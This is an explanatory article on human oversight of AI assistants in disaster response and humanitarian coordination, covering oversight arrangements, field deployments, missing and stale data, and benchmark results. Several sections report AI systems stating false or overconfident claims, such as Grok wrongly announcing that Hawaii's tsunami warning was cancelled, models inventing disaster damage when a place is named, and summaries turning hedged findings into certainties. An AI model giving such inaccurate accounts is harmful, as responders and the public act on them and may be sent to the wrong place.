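# Human oversight of AI assistants in disaster response and humanitarian coordination

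## What do AI assistants do for emergency response teams, and where do people check them?

In disaster response and humanitarian work, an AI assistant is software that uses a language model to help a team read, write and decide. It may condense forty field reports into a page, find the rule on cash grants in a policy archive, rank districts by need or draft the next day's plan. Human oversight is how people examine the tool's output, correct it and, if necessary, stop the tool. Oversight matters here because the person acting on the guidance usually cannot see the place it concerns.

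### The work that the assistants join

No single office runs a disaster response. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, divides the work in the United States into 45 task areas: 20 in response, 16 in recovery and nine in preparedness. Hospitals, utilities, police, public works departments and faith groups all do parts of it with their own staff and authority, and the emergency manager coordinates them. Much of this coordination happens in an emergency operations centre, a room or online team where the agencies share information and decide who sends what where. An incident commander, not the centre, normally directs the crews at the scene, and the centre finds resources for the commander, such as boats, beds and generators.

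Humanitarian coordinators do a similar job with less authority. When a government cannot meet its people's needs alone, United Nations agencies, international charities and local groups help, but none of them can give the others orders. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates their work and collects information on what people need and who is providing it.

Disaster response and humanitarian coordination both rely on documents, and two types come up often. A situation report is a regular summary of a crisis, the needs it creates, the response and the remaining gaps. An incident action plan sets out the objectives, tasks and resources for one period of a response, often 12 or 24 hours. An error in a situation report misleads its readers, while one in an action plan can send a crew to the wrong side of a river.

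Emergency response teams want help with reading because they have a lot of information to sort through and often few staff. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews that the policy group Aspen Digital held with 49 participants between December 2025 and March 2026. Officials from 14 American jurisdictions most often named situational awareness, or knowing what is going on, as their hardest persistent task. One rural manager described filtering "a lot of white noise" to find what partners needed to know. Another participant said nobody wants to flip through a 120-page plan during an incident. More than half of local agencies have one full-time employee or none. That shortage makes an AI assistant appealing, but it also leaves few or no staff to check the assistant's summaries against the original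 reports.

### What the software does

A large language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of what came before, based on patterns in its training text. It can contain a great deal of general information about floods, but someone has to supply any information about a flood that happened this morning.

Retrieval is the usual way to give a model the information it needs. The software searches a store of documents, picks the passages that best match the question and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The reader can then check the answer against those passages. Retrieval does not guarantee that the answer matches the passages, and it cannot find reports from a village that never sent any. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Readers cannot detect one from the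 writing alone, because an invented figure reads as smoothly as a copied one.

Teams use these models as chatbots, copilots or agents. A chatbot answers questions, and a person then decides what to do with the answer. Most of the chatbots discussed here serve responders, though some projects, including Signpost AI, have tested chatbots for affected people. A copilot drafts or suggests text inside software the team already uses, and accepting the draft may take a single click. An agent sends messages, changes records or places orders itself, through its connections to other systems. The same model can power all three. The important difference for oversight is how many human decisions come between the model's output and its consequences.

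### From a field message to an order

Suppose that a river floods, and follow one piece of information on its way to a decision.

1. On Tuesday evening a volunteer texts a coordinator that the bridge has gone, that about sixty families are on the east bank and that their well is foul. The coordinator can intervene at once by phoning back to ask whether anyone counted the families.

2. A clerk enters the message in a database as a location, a number of households and a need for water. The form has no box for the bridge, so that detail goes into a comment. The clerk can mark the entry as unconfirmed, and a colleague can compare it with the original text.

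3. On Wednesday morning a planning officer asks the assistant which communities lack clean water and whether trucks can reach them. The software retrieves the new entry without its comment, along with a report from Monday that the road to the east bank is open. The officer can open both sources, look at the dates and search by hand for anything that the software passed over.

4. The model writes that sixty households on the east bank need water and that the road is open. Each half of the sentence has a source, and the second half is now false. The officer can compare the summary with the passages and strike out the claim about the road.

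5. The assistant recommends sending a water truck. A logistics chief who knows the river can ask about the bridge, and a call to the volunteer would settle the matter. This is a field check, a comparison of the guidance with what people at the location observe.

6. The officer puts the truck into the incident action plan, the commander approves the plan and a dispatcher sends the driver. The commander can refuse, and the dispatcher can hold the truck. The driver can still radio back from the broken bridge, though by then the families have lost half a day.

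A person can step in at every stage, but mistakes are easier to correct early. On Tuesday night, one phone call is enough to correct the record. By the time the plan reaches the commander, it mentions the truck but leaves out the word "about" and the comment on the bridge. The commander, who has the most authority in this chain, therefore has the least information for checking the plan.

Most of the products that Jensen and colleagues examined cover a narrow slice of a task, and one in five cannot function without another product. A team may therefore pass the same fact through several systems, and details can be lost at each transfer. Staff often retype the information themselves. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," a county official told Aspen Digital. Retyping is slow and introduces errors, but it does mean that a person sees the data.

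### Approving, supervising and auditing

People may use "a human in the loop" to mean quite different arrangements. The strictest is approval of every output, where nothing takes effect until a named person accepts it. In the flood, the commander gives this approval by signing. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an agent might dispatch water trucks all day while a duty officer watches, ready to cancel an order. In an audit, a person checks the system's actions afterwards, for example by drawing twenty of the week's truck orders on Friday and comparing them with what the drivers found.

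The difference matters in practice when the reviewer is busy, asleep or cut off. If each order needs approval, no truck leaves until the reviewer responds, whereas under supervision every truck leaves unless the reviewer intervenes, even one bound for a missing bridge. An audit comes too late to call back a truck, but it can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice one order at a time, such as a tool that keeps ranking reports in one language below the rest. An agency can therefore sensibly combine them, requiring approval for actions it cannot undo and auditing the whole operation. An outsider can learn little about an agency's oversight from the phrase "human in the loop" alone.

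### Four assistants and what became of them

The Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation that works with displaced people, built a chatbot to find policies and guidance in its own archives. According to Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)* (2025), the team hosted a small Llama model in the council's own cloud environment and had a working prototype within three months. A small model was enough because the job was to find text rather than compose it, and it might one day run on a local server where connections are poor. Each answer links to its sources so that the user can check it. The team also set strict guardrails against hallucination and wrote rules for handling different versions of the same policy. Its trials showed that the tool could still cite out-of-date documents, or merge two documents on different subjects into one answer that was not quite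 accurate. Catching such errors took time from staff who knew the particular policy well. In June 2025 the council was about to open the prototype to a selected group of users but still needed money for a wider release.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tried AI on slower work. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* describes a trial of generative AI for drafting hazard mitigation plans, in which local governments set out their risks and how they mean to reduce them. A local government without an approved plan cannot draw on certain FEMA grant programmes, which allocated over $3 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, so a poor draft could be expensive. The agency picked communities in two of its regions, offered them training and promised data checks and human review. In October 2024 its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security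 (DHS), announced successful tests of three AI pilots, including this one. But FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* placed FEMA in a preliminary phase, with the finding that teaching users about AI and hearing from communities was "an important first step". This finding concerns people getting used to a tool and doesn't show whether the drafts were any good.

Emergency calls leave a reviewer less time than the hours or days that both of those projects allow. The Seattle Fire Department began using AI on live medical 911 calls in 2023. In June 2026, EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) revealed that the department had done so for more than two years without telling the public. Outsiders therefore could not audit the system, regardless of what staff on shift did with its output. In November, FireRescue1's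 *Tech officer* (2026) added that a 2019 memo had warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, and that the department had not addressed the warning before it began using the tool. Experts called for the department to suspend the tool until it completed a public evaluation.

Westcomm Regional Dispatch, a dispatch centre in Massachusetts, planned to introduce AI for non-emergency calls in phases, with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (August 2026). There were no results at that point. Limiting the AI to non-emergency calls makes ordinary mistakes less serious, provided that a person or system recognises when someone calls that line with an emergency.

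### How far adoption has gone

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues searched for AI-enabled products that could support emergency management, using language models, company databases, web searches, lists of conference exhibitors and recommendations from people in the field. They found 1,892 candidates and, after removing duplicates and products outside their scope, kept 1,179 from 717 companies. Language models also collected the details of each product, which automated tools and human experts then verified. About 53% of the products support response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness. Coordination among several organisations, which is the purpose of an operations centre, is one of the areas with few products. More than 40% of the products are general-purpose tools that were not designed specifically for emergencies.

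This is a count of products on sale, and the researchers did not observe which agencies use them or test how well they perform. The method favours companies with a strong online presence, and the researchers relied almost entirely on public information. They list whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks among the questions that still need funding.

Government offices appear to use AI much less than the market would suggest. A 2025 Argonne National Laboratory study of emergency management offices, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that 23% of local offices and 58% of state offices had some access to AI, but only 11% at either level had it in-house. Local offices serving more than 500,000 residents were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. These figures are more than a year old and may well understate current access. They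 may also miss informal use. Greenberg and Anderson's participants most often described using language models for tasks such as research, notes, translation and incident action planning. Some used personal accounts for this work or had staff who did. Those who used the models unofficially said they entered only public information.

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, published in December, which found that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure combines centres that rely on a tool with centres that are still considering one. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency lines, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency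 Response* describes an earlier survey that also reported a figure of 42%, but for centres that were not using AI and were interested in it. Among the centres that had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation.

Humanitarian staff appear to have adopted AI faster than their employers. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), written with the technology charity Data Friendly Space, gathered 2,539 responses from 144 countries and territories in May and June 2025. Anyone who felt connected to the sector could answer, and 46% of the responses came from sub-Saharan Africa. Some 93% of respondents had used or tried AI tools, and 70% used them daily or weekly. Both figures are probably too high, because the organisers recruited online through their own networks, whose members tend to be comfortable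 with technology, and Data Friendly Space owns an AI platform. Fewer respondents agreed that AI had made operations more efficient (47%) or improved decisions (38%).

Only 8% of respondents described AI as widely integrated in their organisation, and 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. Much of the oversight therefore falls to individual users. An aid worker in Yemen told the researchers that his team used AI to build a spreadsheet template for finding duplicate names on a list of aid recipients. The team then ran the list through the template themselves, so the names never reached the AI tool. This is a sensible precaution, and he said he shared it with his team.

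## Why does missing or context-poor information make the guidance wrong?

Much wrong guidance arises when a model handles its material reasonably well, but the material is incomplete, late or stripped of its local context. In the flood described earlier, a summary faithful to its sources still led to a water truck being sent to a broken bridge. Checking an assistant's answer against its sources catches invented figures, but it cannot reveal information that nobody reported.

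### Places that report little

Rankings of need usually reflect how much each area has reported. A flooded district with working phones, a clinic and three aid agencies sends dozens of messages. A district that has lost its phone mast sends none, so in the database it looks the same as a district that stayed dry. When a coordinator asks the assistant where needs are greatest, the software retrieves the messages that exist and the model summarises them. The district without a phone mast falls to the bottom of the list, even though nobody has made a false statement.

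Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, studied this problem using reports of street flooding in New York from Hurricane Ida in 2021. About four hours into the storm, residents of 177 of the city's 2,221 census tracts had reported a flood. Some of the other tracts were dry and some had unreported floods, but the reports alone could not show which were which. The researchers therefore assumed that floods cluster, so a tract with no reports is probably flooded if residents of every surrounding tract have reported floods. Their model predicted later reports better than the alternatives they tried. They also estimated that people report more in tracts with larger populations, more white residents and more owner-occupied homes.

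Later reports cannot show whether the model was right about a tract where nobody calls. Reports from neighbouring tracts don't help either if the whole valley relied on one phone mast that failed. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes another approach that uses duplicate reports. If one fallen tree brings six calls and a similar tree across town brings one, people near the first tree evidently report more readily. But this approach needs at least one call about each tree.

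### An invented example with two districts

Reporting coverage is the share of true need that appears in the data, so reported need equals true need multiplied by coverage. The figures below are invented.

| District | People in need | Reporting coverage | Reported need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| B | 15,000 | 20% | 3,000 |

An assistant that ranks by reports puts A first by a wide margin, though B has 50% more people in need. Anyone who knew B's coverage could correct the figure by dividing 3,000 by 0.2, but usually nobody knows it. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) explains that an observed count alone is not enough to work out either the true count or the probability of reporting. For example, 3,000 reports could come from 15,000 people at 20% coverage or 6,000 people at 50%.

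Now suppose staff know only that B's coverage is between 10% and 30%, which puts its need between 10,000 and 30,000. B's need is then at least as great as A's across the whole range, which is enough to overturn the ranking but not to settle how much to send. If the assistant uses the middle of the coverage range and gives only the resulting estimate of 15,000, the agency sends 15,000 rations without seeing that the need could be much higher or lower. If the true need is 30,000, half the people in need get nothing. If it is 10,000, then 5,000 rations sit in the wrong district.

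Correcting for missing data is least reliable where coverage is lowest, because the correction divides by the coverage rate. If that rate is off by ten percentage points either way, the estimate for A ranges only from about 8,900 to 11,400, while the estimate for B ranges from 10,000 to 30,000.

A field check adds information that the database never held. Suppose a team goes to B and picks households from a map, because the agency's list contains only people who have already reported. The team asks 400 people in need whether anyone has registered them, and 48 say yes. Coverage is therefore about 12%, and the 3,000 original reports imply that about 25,000 people are in need. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 20,000 to 34,000, but the earlier estimate of coverage limits the upper end to 30,000. The agency has good reason to think that 15,000 rations will fall well short, which it could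 not have learned by recalculating from the original reports alone. If the team could reach only the houses near the road, where registration is probably easier, 25,000 is too low.

### Weak data in real deployments

*What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026), published by the Humanitarian Practice Network, a forum for aid practitioners, describes a flood-warning project in Bangladesh that combined rainfall records with floodplain maps. A model flagged districts where rainfall had begun to resemble the patterns before past floods, and discussions about preparation sometimes started several days earlier as a result. But rain gauges covered the country unevenly, some records had gaps, and the model's confidence fell when the weather departed from historical patterns. Teams had to read its output alongside local knowledge of how the rivers behave.

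In Nigeria, a similar project compared market prices with rainfall to spot unusual movements in food prices before an obvious spike. The price data varied in frequency and reliability. Other forecasting tools used displacement figures, which often arrived late or incomplete from conflict-affected or remote regions. In several instances, Utkar writes, the areas with the weakest data were also the most vulnerable, and their risk indicators were sometimes lower than conditions on the ground suggested. Analysts therefore marked these regions for closer review instead of treating them as lower priority.

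These are mostly predictive models that calculate risk from measurements and images, not assistants that answer questions in words. Utkar is a content writer at Omdena, the company behind the projects, and gives no error rates or examples of districts that a model missed. Still, a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own products, so the admission about low risk scores deserves some weight. If an assistant summarises such a score for a coordinator, the summary has the same weakness and may leave out the analyst's warning.

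### Old reports and the wrong place

Retrieval software usually turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Closeness reflects subject matter much better than it reflects time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question almost equally well, so the search cannot identify the one in force. The same problem arises with Monday's and Thursday's situation reports on one town, and with reports on two villages that share a name. In one test the paper cites, software that tracks versions was 90% accurate, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

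An outdated document can even make a model abandon a correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the right answer had changed. The researchers gave models a genuine but superseded document on questions the models had answered correctly unaided. The document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama and 37% of those from Qwen, two families of openly available models. When the researchers told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The stronger GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Retrieval tools are usually told to "answer only from these passages" to prevent hallucinations, but this instruction also leaves the team more exposed to outdated documents such as Monday's road report.

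Dating the document helped little. In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old evidence fixed and changed only the date of the question, and the models' answers changed modestly. When the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying, the larger models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. A road report marked "valid until Tuesday noon" should therefore be safer than one with only a date at the top. But an official body had withdrawn each rule in the experiment, whereas a river can wash away a bridge without anyone issuing a notice.

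The wrong date can also come from the model's own training. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed satellite, aerial and drone images to 27 models that read both images and text. A model correctly reported no damage in a picture of the port of Beirut taken before the August 2020 explosion. When the request named the port, without mentioning any explosion, the model reported damage that was not in the picture. Across 43 disasters, naming the place raised the rate of false alarms on intact buildings from 7.4% to 12.6%. Naming a place with no well-known disaster cut the detection rate for real damage from 68.5% to 54.5%.

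The researchers then gave each model one imaginary rescue team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. The models sent it to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the famous name than when it had the obscure one. No human analyst took part, so the experiment does not show how many real teams would be sent to the wrong site. It does suggest that an obscure district can lose out both because few reports come from it and because the model's training text contains little about disasters there.

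### Sources that disagree

Suppose a school shelter has 200 free places at nine o'clock and is full by eleven. Both reports are in the assistant's data store when a duty officer asks how many people the school can take. The assistant may give either figure as a plain fact. Relying on the most recent upload is also risky, because a volunteer who regains a signal at noon may send the count from nine.

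Disasters often produce conflicting instructions because different offices work from different information. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Disaster Management in the Era of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a headquarters that allocates shelters from a regional forecast while crews on site, facing flooding that the forecast missed, send evacuees elsewhere. The forecast may be reasonable for the region but useless for a particular street. An assistant that merges the two accounts into one summary hides the disagreement, which is what the officer reading it most needs to see.

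Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) measured how often models take one side when their sources conflict in *ConflictScore*. They split each answer into claims, compared every claim with every source, and counted the claims that some sources supported and others contradicted. They did not count claims that acknowledged both sides. On 100 questions with conflicting sources, about half of the claims from three models took one side. Asking the models for balance changed the share by only a point or two, and a stronger request made one model slightly worse. These were contested questions from the web, not shelter counts, so the rate may not carry over to an operations centre. The small effect of the instruction is more useful to an agency that hopes to solve the problem with a line in the prompt.

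### Local words and languages

A volunteer may call a place by a name that isn't on any official map, perhaps the local word for a ford. A translation tool renders the name as "shallow water". The assistant then files the message under minor flooding, and a later search for crossings doesn't find it. Every output is readable English, so an officer who doesn't speak the volunteer's language has no sign that anything went wrong.

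Pierluigi, de France and Weiss argue in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* that developers train most models largely on Western and English-language text, which can leave the models poor at local nuance. Utkar reports that mixed languages and informal phrasing made tools for sorting incoming messages less accurate. But the place-name error that Chen and colleagues found was larger in languages with a big Wikipedia (10.6 points) than in languages with a small one (2.1 points), presumably because the models had learned more about past disasters in the better-documented languages. An agency therefore cannot assume that a tool makes the same mistakes in Hausa as in English, just more often.

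Even within English, a chatbot's answer can depend on how the user words the question. In June 2025, the news organisation CalMatters tested the chatbot of Cal Fire, California's fire agency. The chatbot listed supplies in response to "What should I have in my evacuation kit?", but questions about a "go bag" returned only a link or a message that it was unsure.

### Caveats that disappear

A field note might read, "Water seems adequate in the villages we visited. We could not reach the north." An agency's weekly report shortens this to "Water seems adequate in the villages visited." A situation report then has "Water is adequate in the district", and an AI assistant asked for a one-page briefing omits the district because no problem was reported there. Each step is a reasonable way to shorten the text, but the final briefing implies that the north has enough water when nobody has checked.

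People left needed context out of summaries long before language models existed, but models add more steps at which this can happen. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that produced situation reports on 13 crises from more than 1,100 documents, with several levels of summary and links to the sources. Many such documents are already summaries, so the links let a reader trace a sentence back one stage, but not to a field note that the source left out.

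The best measurements of how often AI models drop caveats come from medicine, where "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" lead to different treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise clinical notes or rewrite them for patients. Without specific instructions about uncertainty, the models kept the original degree of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the statements marked as uncertain into definite ones. An explicit instruction to keep the hedges did not fully prevent this.

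Repeated paraphrasing can make it worse. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that most of the five models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. With radiology reports, one Claude model had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came at the first step. Another language model judged the certainty, and the 129 people used to check its judgments often disagreed with one another about which of two sentences sounded surer. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the tendency to raise certainty is fairly clear. Translation can add to the distortion. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding languages or models to a chain often increased it, although tighter instructions reduced it.

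### Why the model answers anyway

If no report has come in from District B, a careful colleague would say so. An AI assistant can do the same by declining to answer or stating what is missing, which is called abstention. But models generate text by picking likely words, and this process does not guarantee abstention, even after developers have adjusted the model with sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. In ordinary writing, a question such as "How many people in District B need water?" is usually followed by a number. The model can produce a plausible number from the size of the district and the usual effects of a flood, even if nobody has counted.

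Chen and colleagues isolated this gap-filling by removing the visual evidence. They gave the models the place and date of a known disaster without an image and asked whether a new image would most likely show damage. The models answered yes 80.3% of the time, which is a reasonable guess. But when the researchers supplied a plain grey rectangle as the image, the models reported damaged buildings in 9.2% of responses if the request named the place and date, compared with 0.8% if it named neither.

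Confidence scores are a poor way to detect such answers. In that study, the median stated confidence was 85 out of 100 for false alarms and 90 for correct detections. Some systems search for fresh information only when the model's own answer looks uncertain. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these systems don't look up an outdated fact when the model is confident in it.

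When Chen and colleagues allowed the model to answer "unsure", false alarms became less sensitive to the place name, but the detection of real damage fell by 20 percentage points. An assistant that abstains too readily hides needs, just as missing reports from a district do, and creates work for the staff who must follow up each refusal. An abstention is more useful when it specifies what information is missing ("no reports from B since Monday"), because someone can then act on it.

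### Errors on the public record

Few errors by language-model assistants in real responses are public, and the clearest cases come from tools for the public, not for responders. When Cal Fire's chatbot went live in May 2025, the California Governor's Office promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). A month later, CalMatters asked the chatbot about the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County, and it answered that the fire was 50% contained as of 10 June. That figure was six days old, and containment had since reached 85%. The chatbot also could not provide evacuation orders. About five people at the agency had tested it by asking the questions they expected from the public.

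A more dangerous error came on 29 July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that the authorities had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning at 3.23 pm. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), the warning stayed in force until after 10.30 pm. Four minutes after giving that false time, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. A tester who had asked only the second question would have concluded that the tool worked.

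Official agencies have also published AI errors. In January 2026, a US National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast for Idaho on a map with invented towns, including "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed a local office had used generative AI to make the base map. The winds were mild and the invented names were easy to spot, but a real but incorrect town name would have been much harder to notice.

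Policing offers a closer parallel to an assistant inside an operations centre. West Midlands Police in England used Microsoft Copilot while preparing intelligence on whether football fans could safely attend a match, and the intelligence included an earlier fixture that never took place. An inspection ordered by the Home Secretary uncovered the error. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that the chief constable had previously told MPs that the force did not use AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that a false report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship led the US military to start planning a response.

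Both cases come from outside disaster response, but they suggest why so few failures have been published. Few people read an internal summary, and after a chaotic week it may be impossible to tell whether the assistant, the database or the road caused a late delivery. The shortage of published failures is therefore weak evidence that the tools are accurate.

### What a better model can fix

Better software can fix much of this because the necessary information is already somewhere in the system. It can retrieve the current version of a report, show that two sources conflict, keep the word "about", recognise a local place name if someone has supplied a list, and print "no reports" where it now prints nothing.

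Larger models are not necessarily better for this purpose. Chen and colleagues found that the place-name effect grew by 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Even when the prompt gave the true share of damaged buildings, naming the place and date raised false alarms by 6.6 points. Fixing this probably requires changing how models weigh what they learned in training against the information they are given.

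No model can recover an observation that nobody made. It can estimate District B's need from its population, its neighbours or a satellite image, and these estimates help an agency decide where to look first. But they cannot establish whether the well is foul this morning, whether families will drink from it anyway or whether they would rather have fuel to boil the water. Vinck and Pham, in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, warn agencies against asking a language model to answer as the affected community would. They co-founded KoboToolbox, a platform for collecting survey data, so they have an interest in surveys continuing. Their objection still holds, because the simulated answers come from text about other people at other times. If no reports are arriving from District B because its phone mast is down, the agency needs to send someone with a radio.

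## How well do language models perform on disaster-response tests?

The best language models answer nearly every factual question about disasters correctly when given the right document. They make more mistakes when they plan several linked steps or write a report with citations. These results come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Benchmarks normally supply the information the model needs, so they are weak evidence of how well an assistant performs when a report is missing or out of date.

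### Answering questions from documents

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 questions on eight kinds of disaster, including floods, disease outbreaks and armed conflict. Language models drafted the questions from real documents, and disaster researchers corrected the drafts. Two thousand of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a written answer.

The researchers tested 20 models under three conditions. Models received only the question in the first condition, and the question with the passage containing the answer in the second. In the third, they received the question with that passage shuffled among four distractors, which ranged from closely related to irrelevant. This last condition resembles using a retrieval tool that returns the right report along with four others. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that four of the models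 answered correctly.

| Model | Question only | Correct passage | Correct passage and four distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% |

These four models lost only one to four percentage points when distractors were present, although the paper's abstract describes a sharp decline. But GPT-5.2's errors on the 2,000 questions rose from seven with the correct passage alone to 66 with distractors. A team that asked 100 such questions a day would go from one wrong answer every three days to about three a day. Qwen-3-8B, an open model small enough for an agency to run on its own server, matched GPT-5.2 with the correct passage alone and nearly matched it with distractors.

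GPT-5.2 scored 93% without seeing any passage, which shows how much of the test is general knowledge. One question asks which human activities cause acid rain. Another asks how to handle a hepatitis test kit, with storing it in direct sunlight as one of the wrong options. A model can answer both correctly from its training text alone.

Whenever the researchers supplied passages, one contained the answer, so the test cannot show what a model does when nobody has written the necessary report. *DisasterLex* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It describes a system that connects experts' terms to disaster databases, and its 75 test cases include a score for telling the user what data is available. Another AI model gave the system, running on Gemini 3.1 Flash, 4.4 out of 5 for this and 3.0 for queries that combine several tables. The result suggests that developers can build a tool that tells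 users about gaps in its data, even if its analysis is weaker.

DisastQA also measures what written answers leave out, which multiple-choice questions cannot show. For 200 of the written questions, the researchers split the reference answer into single facts, which they call keypoints. Keypoint coverage is the share of these facts that the model's answer includes.

In one example, a passage reports that Hurricane Y flooded coastal towns, cut power to over 200,000 households and closed several roads. A model answers that the hurricane "caused flooding and severe damage in coastal towns". The answer includes one of the three facts, so its coverage is 33%. An officer reading it would not know to send generators or to route trucks around the closed roads. Coverage measures only omissions, so the answer loses no marks for adding "severe damage", which the passage does not mention.

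When given the correct passage, GPT-5.2 covered 94.6% of the keypoints and Gemini 3 Pro 96.5%. With distractors, GPT-5.2 covered 93.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.5%. The average reference answer has 4.4 keypoints, so even GPT-5.2 would omit roughly one required fact in every three or four answers. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.2 sometimes got the general story right but left out quantities such as casualty figures.

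### Planning several steps

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from the same group, tested planning. It gave 14 models 233 plain-language requests and descriptions of 26 tools, which are analysis programs that do tasks such as forecasting rain, estimating flood depth or finding damaged buildings in satellite images. For each request, the model had to list the right tools in order, state each tool's inputs and outputs, and show which steps depended on earlier ones. A plan counted as correct only if every detail matched the reference plan, a standard known as exact match.

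Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 73.39% (171 of the 233 tasks), using a method that generates several candidate plans and keeps the most promising one. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, each reached 65.67% with its own best method. The method could matter as much as the model. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason in writing before giving its plan, its score fell from 58% to 36%, mostly because it filled in the inputs and outputs wrongly.

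Accuracy fell sharply on plans of more than two steps with every model and method tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost perfect on one-step tasks but got 53% to 61% of four-step tasks right, depending on the method. The average task needs 2.5 steps and only three tasks need five or more, so the benchmark offers little evidence about longer plans, such as incident action plans, which can easily contain dozens of linked tasks.

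An early mistake can cause errors in later steps, which makes it hard to tell what a model is bad at. Suppose a plan should forecast the rain, estimate the flood depth and then work out how fast traffic can move through the water. If the model picks the wrong tool for flood depth, the traffic step also gets the wrong input, so a simple count shows two errors when the model made only one.

The researchers' first-point-of-failure method avoids this double counting. It compares the model's plan with the reference plan step by step, checking the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the links to earlier steps, and stops at the first difference. If every shared step matches, it checks whether the model stopped too early or added unnecessary steps.

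Across all models and methods, 8,523 of 16,310 plans failed. With four of the five methods, between 50% and 58% of the failures began with the wrong tool, and around 30% began with wrong inputs or outputs. Many of the tools have similar descriptions. For example, one finds objects in fog and another finds them in low light, and a plan that uses the wrong one still reads sensibly. Most of the remaining failures came from unnecessary extra steps, and hardly any came from bad formatting.

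Exact match is a strict standard, because a team might be able to use a plan that differs from the reference. The researchers also never ran the plans, so the scores don't show whether the plans produce correct results. Even a plan that matches the reference can produce a wrong flood map if the rainfall data is bad.

Longer plans are harder partly because each added step is another chance for an error. If a plan has five steps, each step is 90% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the whole plan to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to be about 98% reliable. If a person checks the work after each step and corrects half of the errors before the next, each step becomes 95% reliable and the whole plan succeeds about 77% of the time.

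Real errors are often not independent, since one outdated road report can cause mistakes in several steps. If Gemini is nearly perfect on single steps, multiplying its accuracy across four steps predicts a nearly perfect result, but its actual result was far lower. Longer tasks probably add other difficulties, such as passing the right result from one step to the next. A team that tests each step separately may therefore overestimate how well the whole plan will work.

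### Writing situation reports

Decostanzi and colleagues built a situation-report system that writes its own questions about a crisis, searches the documents and answers with citations. GPT-4o wrote the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers. Three humanitarian experts judged 150 of the questions, from three of the 13 events. On average, they rated 84.7% as relevant, 84.0% as important and 76.4% as urgent. One expert found 93% of the questions relevant and another only 73%, so some of the apparent error comes from disagreement about what belongs in a situation report.

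The researchers evaluated ten answers from each event, 130 in all. Human annotators rated 86.3% of them relevant and then compared 983 claims with 1,146 citations. Of the citations, 76.3% supported the claim they were attached to (citation precision), and 76.4% of the claims were fully supported by their citations (citation recall). On average, an answer made between seven and eight claims, of which nearly two lacked full support.

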